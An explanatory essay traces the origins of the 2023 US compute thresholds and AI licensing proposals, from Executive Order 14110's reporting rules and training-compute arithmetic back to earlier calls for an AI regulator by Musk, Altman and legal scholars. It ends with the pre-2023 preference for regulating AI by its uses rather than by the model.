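# Where the AI compute thresholds and licensing proposals of 2023 came from

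## What was proposed in 2023, and what would count as an earlier origin?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies to an AI model or its developer. The United States adopted one on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 of the order required the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest training runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes this as the "first living example" of a compute threshold. At a hearing in May 2023, senators had heard a stronger proposal to require developers of the most capable models to get a government licence.

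President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, 2025), but compute thresholds outlasted it. The European Union wrote one into its AI Act in 2024, and the California legislature passed a bill containing another, but the governor vetoed it. How much of this did the officials and witnesses of 2023 invent, and how much did they take from earlier writing, law and practice? Answering that requires being precise about what they proposed.

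### What section 4.2 required

The text of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official gazette, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting requirements on two groups. One was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These companies had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about:

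- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had done relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

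The other group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

A definition built on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, and the order wanted to hear about training plans. Section 4.2(b) dealt with this by way of numbers. It told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and supplied interim ones:

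| What the order covered | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second |

Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calculated in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) that the figure in the third row corresponded to around 50,000 of the best AI chips of the day. At a typical 30% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in about 40 days.

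Section 4.2(c) also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Under the interim conditions for these reports, a training run had to both exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster above the size threshold. Fist noticed that a foreign developer could therefore rent a smaller cluster for longer and train an equally powerful model without triggering a report.

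Commerce sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a standing rule requiring quarterly notifications, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The draft kept the 10^26 threshold, raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that 10^26 was above all or virtually all models then in use. According to CNAS, administration officials had said they meant to cover future systems, not existing ones.

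### Training compute

Everything above depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish it from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. The law-journal article likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at that rate. The order uses both kinds of quantity, but its wording does little to distinguish them. It describes 10^26 as a "quantity of computing power", although this is a total, while the 10^20 for clusters is a rate. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would do the A100's week of work in about two seconds.

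Most operations in AI training involve floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually store decimals. Researchers therefore often measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The order counted integer operations too.

For a language model there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, explains where the 6 comes from. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because it involves two calculations of similar size, one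 for the parameters and one for the intermediate values between layers. That adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six. The estimate leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, which typically took less than 10% of the total compute in the models that OpenAI was comparing.

GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion, to be exact) and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

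6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 operations.

The order's general threshold is therefore a little over 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Its biological threshold is about a third of GPT-3's training compute, which developers in 2023 could easily reach. A model with a trillion parameters would have to train on roughly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train than a larger one. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Qwen3-1.7B, a Chinese model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took 3.7 × 10^23 operations, more than GPT-3's, though it has about a hundredth of the parameters. Anyone who suggested before 2023 that the law should single out models by parameter count was therefore proposing a different rule from a compute threshold,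 even if the motive was the same.

The formula has needed some adjustments since 2020. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for each token, so N counts only their active parameters. Trinity Large, another model on the *ÜberWeb* list, has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own output, needs extra terms. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each token the model generates, or ten if a second model serves as a reference. The same paper still uses 6 × N × D for ordinary pretraining, the initial large run on a broad body of text.

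The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act also let developers estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. In one example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%.

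To turn the idea of a compute threshold into a rule, regulators have to specify what to count as well as a number, and the executive order left much of that open. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, because it usually adds only about 1% and other companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The EU includes it, and the Commerce Department apparently would have too, since its draft rule defined training to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. The draft also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, in line with the GPT-3 arithmetic. Counting them as one would have halved every estimate and in effect doubled the threshold.

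### Reporting, registration and licensing

Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Under a reporting requirement, it informs the government and carries on. Under a registration requirement, it must enter the model in an official record that the authorities, and perhaps the public, can consult. Under a licensing system, it must apply and wait for approval, and if the government refuses, it may not train the model, or may not release it. All three could require the same paperwork, but only licensing lets the government decide whether the project goes ahead. The boundaries can blur in practice. If a product must be registered before it can be sold, and the registrar can refuse to register it, registration is effectively a licence.

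The executive order required only reports. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, pointed out within days that it did not require approval before deployment or address what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate. Heim and Koessler go further. They read the order as requiring companies only to report any red-team tests they had run and any steps they had taken to secure their weights, not to do either. They still expect the reporting duty to have some force, because a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. That seems right, though the pressure depends on officials reading the reports and caring about the contents.

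A compute threshold can trigger heavier duties than this. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but does not have to obtain a licence before training.

A rule for the most capable models also doesn't have to use compute. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, uses a classified test of cyber abilities to identify "covered frontier models". It invites developers to give the government early access voluntarily, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The trigger for a rule and the duty it imposes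 are therefore separate choices, and they can have separate histories. A call for AI licences in 2016, for example, would anticipate the Senate proposal of 2023 but not section 4.2, which contained no licence, and the person making it might never have considered training compute.

### Three grades of origin

Earlier ideas can stand in quite different relations to the policies of 2023, and it helps to have names for them.

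A **precedent** is an earlier statement of a similar idea, whether or not it influenced anyone. A speaker's remark that powerful AI should need a permit would qualify.

A **worked-out proposal** is an idea specified in enough detail to write into a rule. A compute threshold needs at least a unit, a figure or a method for choosing one, and a duty on an identifiable party. One test is whether an official could have copied the proposal into section 4.2 without making up the important parts.

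A **documented link** is evidence that the people who wrote the 2023 policies knew an earlier idea and used it. A citation in the official text or a drafter's own account is good evidence. An author's connections in government or a paper's convenient timing is weaker evidence.

A documented link to an earlier source does not imply that the source was a worked-out proposal, because drafters may take a vague suggestion and work out the details themselves. They may also never read a complete and careful scheme.

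Resemblance alone makes an earlier proposal a precedent, not an origin, because people who face the same problem often find the same solution. Heim and Koessler list several reasons for a regulator to use training compute. It is cheap to measure, developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it, and it tracks cost, so small firms stay out of scope. Two people working independently could both arrive at a compute threshold for these reasons. They could also have drawn on a common source, such as the published research showing that models improve predictably with more compute. In addition, people made thousands of suggestions about AI before 2023, and the ones that look prophetic are those that happen to match what came later.

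Heim and Koessler observe that other fields also use an easily measured number as a first filter. The EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union, and the US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Much like section 4.2, both use a crude number to decide what gets a closer look. But Heim and Koessler offer no evidence that anyone drafting the order had either in mind, and the resemblance alone makes these precedents, not origins.

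The cloud provisions in section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order have a documented link to Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which they cite by number and use for their definitions of cloud services. The European Commission likewise gives the 6 × N × D formula with a footnote to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The Federal Register text gives no citation or reason for the figure of 10^26.

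### Five parts to trace

The origins of a compute threshold have to be traced part by part, because one paragraph of law can combine an old statute, a recent metric and a new number. Heim and Koessler divide the design of such a rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require above it. The last three apply directly to a history of the 2023 policies, which also needs to cover the testing of models by outsiders and the legal authority for the scheme.

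| Part | What the policies of 2023 contained | What a worked-out earlier version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Total operations in training | A rule that depends on training compute, and a way to count it |
| Number | 10^26 in general, 10^23 for biological models, 10^20 per second for clusters | A figure, or a method that yields one |
| Duty | Reports in the order; licences in the Senate proposal | Who must tell or ask whom, about what, and when |
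| Outside test | Reports to the government on red-team results | Testers independent of the developer, with access before release |
| Legal power | The Defense Production Act, a statute of 1950, for the reports on models and clusters | A law that already lets officials demand the information, or withhold permission |

The fourth row needs a distinction between internal and external testing. Section 4.2 called for the results of red-team tests but did not require anyone outside the company to run them, so the company's own staff could have done all the testing. External pre-deployment evaluation, in which people outside the developer test a model before release, is more demanding, and an earlier source for one idea is not necessarily a source for the other.

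The grades also differ in how much we can conclude from a failed search. A missing documented link is weak evidence that there was no influence, because much of the work on an executive order leaves no public trace, and a drafter may have relied on a paper without citing it. But worked-out proposals are generally published, because the people who write them want officials to read them. If nobody can find one from before 2023 for a given part, the drafters probably had to come up with that part themselves.

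## Who called for an AI regulator or AI licences before 2023?

Proposals for a government AI agency go back at least to 2014, and by 2017 an American law review had published a detailed case for banning the sale of some algorithms until an agency approved them. These ideas came from two groups who rarely cited each other. Technology executives, who worried mostly about future machines more capable than any person, asked for oversight in interviews and blog posts but said little about how it would work. Legal scholars worried more about products such as self-driving cars and hiring software, and described in some detail what an agency could do. The policies of 2023 were closer to the executives' proposals in what they sought to regulate, but closer to the scholars' in how they would regulate it.

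### Musk, Microsoft and Google

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" when answering an audience question at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference on 24 October 2014. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he added that he was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be "some regulatory oversight", maybe both national and international. He did not say who should oversee AI or what powers they should have.

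In July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that governments usually set up a regulator only after years of accidents and public anger, and that with AI this would be too late. In the transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he compares the regulator he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration. He said hardly anyone would want to abolish that agency and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a bad quarter.

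He also argued that competition made a regulator necessary. A company whose rivals were building AI had to build it too or be crushed, and if it slowed down, its shareholders would ask why. Only a regulator could tell all the competitors at once to pause and check that their systems were safe. They could go ahead once "the regulators are convinced that it is safe to proceed".

That is in substance a licence, but Musk didn't say which companies would have to stop, at what stage of their work, or what would convince the regulators. His immediate request was more modest. GeekWire reported from the same meeting that he wanted the federal government to set up an agency now, whose first job would be to "gain insight". Three weeks later, Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, again described him as calling on governments to learn about the technology.

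The large AI companies asked for less than a regulator or licences. In 2018, Microsoft called for laws on facial recognition. This was use-based regulation, meaning rules triggered by what an AI system is used for, and it would not have applied to a general-purpose model. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wrote in a January 2020 article about AI as a whole that governments should regulate it, but he proposed neither a new agency nor a licence.

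### Altman's "certain checkpoint"

Sam Altman wrote the most detailed of the executives' proposals in 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he was president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wrote that the US government, and every other government, should regulate the development of what he called superhuman machine intelligence, although he thought it was probably still decades away. He wrote that the US would need a new agency to do this because the government had lost the technology industry's trust.

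The agency's first task would be to observe progress. It would look around the world for groups that seemed to be training a powerful AI or getting help from one. It would also watch the companies working on SMI, which would periodically show regulators what their systems could do but would not have to disclose their methods.

Altman then turned to safeguards against accidents. "Beyond a certain checkpoint", the law could require developers to work only on computers cut off from all networks. It could also require human intervention before each new round of the software's self-improvement, and third-party reviews of parts of the code. Altman was not optimistic that these measures would prevent anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link.

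Altman's remaining requests were more speculative. Developers would have to build the first SMI so that it could not harm humanity, could detect rival systems but take no action against them, and would otherwise leave the world alone. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to do this. He also wanted plenty of research funding for groups that complied, and a longer-term plan for living alongside SMI.

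He expected the rules to work because venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws, and because he thought a well-resourced group was more likely to build SMI than a "lone wolf in a garage". A compute threshold depends on the same assumption about resources, because it applies only to developers who can afford enormous training runs.

Parts of Altman's post closely resemble section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order. Showing capabilities to regulators resembles reporting red-team results, and searching for groups that might be training an SMI resembles requiring the owners of large computing clusters to report them. The third-party reviews are a precedent for outside scrutiny, though reading a program's code is quite different from testing how a trained model behaves. But Altman gave no unit or figure for the "certain checkpoint", and no method for choosing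 one, and he called his own proposals "not nearly specific enough". He also did not propose a licence, since a developer past the checkpoint would have to follow extra rules but would not need permission to continue.

A footnote in the post discusses computing power in relation to when SMI might arrive. Altman suggests taking the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, assuming that the average neuron fires five times a second, and asking when a computer will be able to simulate that. These figures imply 5 × 10^14 signals per second. If one signal counts as one operation, two of the A100 chips described earlier are already faster. This number is a speed, whereas section 4.2's main threshold is a total. Altman used it for forecasting and did not suggest that it should have legal consequences.

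The acknowledgements may matter more than the footnote. Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Two others were Holden Karnofsky, who went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Altman himself asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. So people who became important in the later debate were already discussing how governments might regulate the most powerful AI eight years earlier. There is no documented link from these discussions to the text of the order, and commenting on a draft does not imply agreeing with it.

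### Were the executives sincere?

A company that asks for regulation may stand to gain from it. Large firms can afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business. A company that joins the discussion early may get to shape the rules, and a vague request earns goodwill without committing anyone to anything.

Companies in neighbouring industries have had such motives. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, noted in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings Institution, 2014) that Google had lobbied Nevada and other states to regulate driverless cars. He assumed the company wanted to remove doubts about whether its cars were legal. Musk also had a commercial request for the governors. Before he turned to the dangers of AI, he asked some of them to lift laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to consumers, according to AppleMagazine's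 *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017).

The second example can be read either way. Musk opposed a rule that was costing Tesla money, as one would expect, but he also asked for one that could cost it money, since Tesla was developing self-driving software. He told the governors that being regulated was "not fun".

The case for sincerity is strongest for the earliest statements. In 2014 and early 2015 no American official was proposing a licence for advanced AI, so executives had no official proposal to influence. Altman's business was backing start-ups, which licensing tends to hurt most, and he conceded that regulation would have "some unavoidable cost" to innovation. Musk's argument about competition also explains why a sincerely worried developer would want a regulator, since a company that slows down loses its place unless all its rivals slow down too.

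Even so, the same argument would appeal to a company that had fallen behind and wanted the leaders to wait. Altman wanted public money for groups that followed the rules, and he co-founded one possible recipient, OpenAI, in December 2015. His post does not mention plans for a laboratory, so this is only grounds for suspicion. The motives of Microsoft and Google are harder to judge. Both were selling AI products by the time they spoke, and the European Union was preparing its own rules when Pichai's article appeared. They had good commercial reasons to take part whether or not they believed what they wrote.

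If a company had accepted a specific rule that would clearly hurt it, that would settle whether it was sincere, but none of these statements did so. Musk and Altman probably meant what they said, since they had little to gain at the time, but the evidence on the two large companies fits both sincerity and self-interest. For the history of the 2023 policies, the vagueness of the statements is a bigger problem than the motive, because officials can copy even a self-serving proposal if it is specific enough, and these were not.

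### Advice, liability or a ban

The scholars' proposals differ most in how much power the agency would have over a company that wanted to sell an AI system. Calo would have given it none. He began with the US road safety regulator, which lacked the expertise to examine Toyota's software when drivers reported that their cars were accelerating by themselves. The regulator had to ask NASA to do it, and NASA cleared the software in February 2011. The same year, Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars, but defined them so broadly that the law covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance. The legislature had to replace the definition.

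Calo proposed a small Federal Robotics Commission staffed by engineers and lawyers. It would fund research, advise other agencies and legislators, bring together people from industry and universities, and file briefs in court cases that depended on complicated software. It would not have issued licences, because he thought a general enforcement regime would be "highly undesirable" so early in the technology's development, but he thought it might later become the core of an agency that regulated robotics. That prospect worried libertarians. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* objected that, judging by other bureaucracies, the commission might not stay advisory despite Calo's good intentions.

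Two years later, Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. It would rely instead on liability, the law on who pays when something causes harm. Anyone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning carelessness in designing, making or operating it. Uncertified systems would be subject to strict liability, under which the victim need only show that the system caused the harm. This liability would also be "joint and several". If an uncertified system did $10 million of damage, the victim could collect the whole amount from the developer, the seller or the operator, and whoever paid would have to sue the others for their shares.

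To get a certificate, a developer would test the system under the agency's rules and hand over the results, the complete source code and a description of every test environment. The agency would then do its own testing. It would judge the system against published standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm, whether the system's goals matched human interests, and whether people could control it. A certificate might cover only certain settings. If victims of a certified system won their case but every company responsible was insolvent, the agency would pay them from a fund.

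Scherer chose this design because he thought a power to ban would stifle innovation and doubted that regulators could keep track of AI research in advance. He wrote that a project might involve dozens of people in different countries and require "little physical infrastructure". A compute threshold assumes the opposite, that the most capable models need so much hardware that they are hard to hide. Scherer's view was reasonable in 2016, and it helps explain why a lawyer designing an AI agency would not have thought of counting operations.

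The weakness of Scherer's scheme is that liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. A developer with $100 million in assets has as much to lose from a $100 million accident as from a $100 billion one. Scherer conceded that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, something as strict as drug approval might be necessary.

Andrew Tutt called for an AI regulator in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which he had posted online in draft the year before. The title refers to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it in the United States. Tutt compared drugs to machine-learning systems, which were becoming similarly opaque. Doctors often prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, relying on trials that show they are safe and effective. IBM's engineers likewise could not say for certain why Watson, their quiz-playing computer,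 had answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities.

His agency could set standards, require companies to disclose information, and, for "certain algorithms slated for use in certain applications", require approval before deployment. It would work with each applicant to design studies that could show its algorithm was safe. It could attach conditions to an approval, for example by allowing a driving system only on motorways. The law would penalise anyone who marketed an unapproved algorithm or used an approved one for an unapproved purpose.

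Under one standard Tutt suggested, a manufacturer would have to show with 95% statistical confidence that its self-driving car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers in 2012. If fatal accidents occur at random and at exactly that rate, the probability of having none in m hundred million miles is e^(−1.13m), which falls to 5% when m is about 2.65. The manufacturer would therefore have to run its cars for around 265 million miles without a fatal accident to meet the standard. That would be very expensive, but the manufacturer would know what to measure. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no equivalent of the fatality rate, so an agency could not have applied Tutt's method to it without first inventing the tests.

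Tutt also responded to the general objections that federal agencies lose sight of everything outside their own mission, choose their priorities according to the news, and treat similar risks inconsistently. He argued that a well-designed agency, with more expertise and more insulation from politics, could avoid these failings at least as well as the states could. He thought state-by-state regulation would only produce a patchwork of safety standards.

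In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed that the law should presume high-risk AI models to be unlawful until their developers showed otherwise. Their journal article *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) turned this presumption into an explicit licensing requirement. Before selling a high-risk system, a company would have to show that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable, and a public authority would decide whether to authorise it. The fees would help pay for the regulator. The article came out on 6 November 2023, a week after President Biden signed the executive order, so only the 2022 version counts as a forerunner.

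Malgieri and Pasquale's main argument against punishing companies afterwards is that fines become a cost of doing business. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) later made a similar point about drugs. Because a company cannot sell a drug without approval, it has a strong reason to comply and to produce evidence about the drug that might not otherwise exist. Malgieri and Pasquale add that a late ban can itself do harm. When the Italian data protection authority acted in early 2023 against Replika, a chatbot that many people treated as a companion, some users were distressed to lose it. If the authority had reviewed the product before release, it could have avoided choosing between two harms.

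As they note, the German government's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, had already brought licences into official discussion. It recommended licensing procedures or preliminary checks for algorithmic systems with appreciable potential for harm. Its categories, like theirs, depended on the harm a system could do in use.

### What would have needed a licence

Suppose a company in 2022 had planned to train a general-purpose language model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold the executive order later set. The scholars' proposals would have affected the company as follows.

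| Proposal | Before training | Before sale | What triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calo | Nothing | Nothing | No rule; the commission gives advice |
| Scherer | Nothing, but tests outside the agency's rules carry strict liability | A voluntary certificate that limits liability | Commercial sale or use of anything the agency defines as AI |
| Tutt | Nothing | Approval, if the model is meant for a listed application | Complexity, opacity and danger, together with intended use |
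| Malgieri and Pasquale | Nothing | Proof that the system is lawful, if it is high-risk | Potential for harm, judged mainly by use |

Nobody in this group would have required a company to tell the government about a training run, let alone get permission for it. They modelled their agencies on regulators of finished products. Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report training that was under way or planned. Altman's short post was closer to the order on this point than any of the law articles, because he was interested in who was "training such an intelligence".

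Tutt's scale for sorting algorithms by complexity comes close to model-level regulation, in which the properties of the model itself trigger the rule. Type 0 is a "white box" that follows fixed instructions. Type 1 is not fully deterministic but is still easy to predict and explain, while Type 2 is a "black box" that is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Type 3 can pass for human in conversation, and Type 4 can improve itself recursively. Tutt's proposed agency would scrutinise only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types and leave the great majority of algorithms alone. The executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is likewise meant to pick out a few worrying systems by what they can do. But Tutt gave officials no way to measure whether a model was Type 2 or Type 3, and in his scheme the need for approval still depended partly on what the algorithm was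 used for.

Scherer also proposed exempting developers from strict liability while they tested an uncertified system, provided they kept the tests contained. To ensure this, he suggested, the agency's rules might exclude tests on networked computers, on robots, or "on systems above a certain threshold of computational power". This would have made a legal rule depend on an amount of computing, seven years before the executive order, but it is only a faint precedent for the order's metric. Scherer seems to have meant the power of the machine on which a test ran, whereas section 4.2 of the order counts the operations used to train a model. A developer who crossed his threshold would have lost the exemption but would not have had to report anything. He gave no figure for the threshold and no method for setting one.

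Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that regulators could begin with systems used by, or affecting, more than a million people. Like a training compute threshold, this would keep small firms out of scope, but the number of people affected can't be known until a product is in use. It also measures how far harm could spread, while a compute threshold is meant to indicate what a model might be capable of.

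### Who had read whom

These scholars built on one another's work. Tutt says he is indebted to Calo's paper and thanks Pasquale, whose 2015 book *The Black Box Society* he used for his scale of disclosure requirements. Malgieri and Pasquale cite both Tutt and the book as earlier arguments for approval in advance. They also cite Saule Omarova's 2012 article *License to Deal*, which proposed mandatory approval for complex financial products. Tutt also refers to a proposal for an "FDA for financial innovation". Legal scholars had therefore proposed the drug-approval model for opaque financial products before they proposed it for AI.

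The connections to the executives are weaker. Scherer quoted Musk's 2014 remarks near the start of his article and called it striking that technology industry leaders were voicing such concerns. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser for comments on a draft, as Altman had. This shared reader shows some overlap between the two conversations, but not a common project.

By the spring of 2023, policy analysts in Washington knew the scholarly proposals. A study by the R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, cites Calo, Scherer and Tutt, along with a December 2021 Brookings article in which the economist Anton Korinek called for a new agency to regulate advanced AI. R Street opposed the idea. In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, it complained that some policymakers were now floating licences for powerful AI systems and a pre-market approval regime, and it used Tutt's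 phrase to describe what they wanted. This is good evidence that the phrase had lasted, but not that anyone drafting the executive order had read Tutt's article. The order contained no approval regime for the article to have influenced. Tutt was a lawyer at the Department of Justice when he published the article in 2017, but he wrote in a personal capacity, and his job there is weak evidence of a link to a policy that a different administration made six years later.

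Between 26 and 30 January 2023, Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 American adults whether they would favour a federal agency that regulated the use of AI much as the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Fifty-five per cent were in favour and 41% opposed, with a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points. Support was 76% among people under 35, 70% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans. Sixty per cent of the respondents had already heard of ChatGPT, which had been released two months earlier. At least one later citation wrongly dates the poll to January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and gives the level of support as 52%. Monmouth had also polled Americans about AI in 2015, but it reported no earlier figure for this question. Its 2023 release said that "some political leaders" had floated the idea of an FDA-like agency, so the analogy had reached politicians at least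 three months before the Senate hearing.

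## Why did most AI policy before 2023 regulate uses and not models?

Most legal scholars who proposed AI agencies expected them to judge a system largely by its use, and officials in Brussels, London and Washington planned their rules the same way. Under use-based regulation, a program that ranks job applicants can face strict rules while one that recommends songs faces none, even if both run on the same model. Section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order, by contrast, regulated models themselves.

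Regulating AI by use made sense while most AI products were built for one task. By 2021 officials knew about systems that could do many tasks. In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, EU governments were discussing a draft law that put duties on the companies developing these systems but did not mention compute.

### Rules that followed the purpose

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal banned a few practices, such as public authorities scoring people on their social behaviour. It put heavy requirements on a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and policing, required little more than disclosure for products like chatbots, and placed almost no requirements on other uses. The rules for a system depended mainly on its "intended purpose". The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), a later version of the bill, defined this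 as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company selling face-recognition software to the police would therefore have many duties, while one selling the same software to sort holiday photographs might have none.

In the United States, this default continued after a change of president. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, issued in November 2020 under President Trump, the White House budget director Russell Vought (2020) told federal agencies to consider new rules only after deciding that they were necessary. He warned that rigid rules prescribing technical specifications would usually be "impractical and ineffective" because AI was changing so fast. His memorandum (M-21-06) focused on "narrow" AI, systems that learn specialised tasks in one domain, although OpenAI had published GPT-3 about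 six months earlier. An agency that followed the memorandum would have had no reason to look for a compute threshold, though one would not necessarily have gone against Vought's advice, since it does not dictate how to build a model. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* criticised the memorandum but called its scope reasonable.

*Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), published under President Biden on 4 October 2022, set out non-binding principles. Vought had wanted to restrain regulators, whereas the Blueprint was meant to protect civil rights, but its scope also depended on how a system was used. It applied wherever an automated system could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical needs. The law firm Akin Gump, in *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'*, quotes its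 definition of an automated system, which covers anything that "uses computation", however little, to make or aid decisions. The Blueprint would therefore cover a spreadsheet that ranked prospective tenants, but it would not cover even the largest language model until someone used it for something of that kind.

The Blueprint went a little beyond intended use. According to the text reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, developers should test systems before deployment, reduce unsafe outcomes "including those beyond the intended use", and be prepared not to deploy at all. A year later the same administration issued the executive order.

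Britain stated the principle most plainly. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (July 2022) proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Existing regulators would interpret common principles for their own sectors, initially without new legal duties. The department asked how to protect people's rights when developers trained large language models on material taken from the web, but it did not propose separate rules for these models.

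Industry liked the approach too. In January 2020, *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020) proposed that a company first assess how much harm its system could do, based on the intended use, the people using it, how heavily they relied on it and how much it did without human involvement. Riskier uses would need a more detailed, documented assessment that others could audit. IBM also reported that 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred "precision regulation" of technology, while under 10% of each group supported "broad regulation". This is weak evidence of what people wanted, because few respondents would choose the less flattering label.

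The IBM scheme distinguished "providers", who contribute research and tools, from "owners", who train, control or operate the models in commercial use. Grouping training with operation was reasonable in 2020, because a bank that wanted to detect fraud would often train a model on its own transactions. The grouping works badly when thousands of companies rent models from the same few developers, because those companies control how the models are used but not how they are trained.

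### The case for regulating uses

Whether a model does harm depends heavily on where people use it. An AI system that misses 5% of tumours in medical scans will probably save lives if it replaces radiologists who miss 10%, but lead to more deaths if they miss only 2%. Vought asked agencies to make this comparison between an AI application and whatever it would replace. A general-purpose model has nothing to be compared with until someone chooses a use, so a regulator who examines only the model cannot tell whether it would make people safer.

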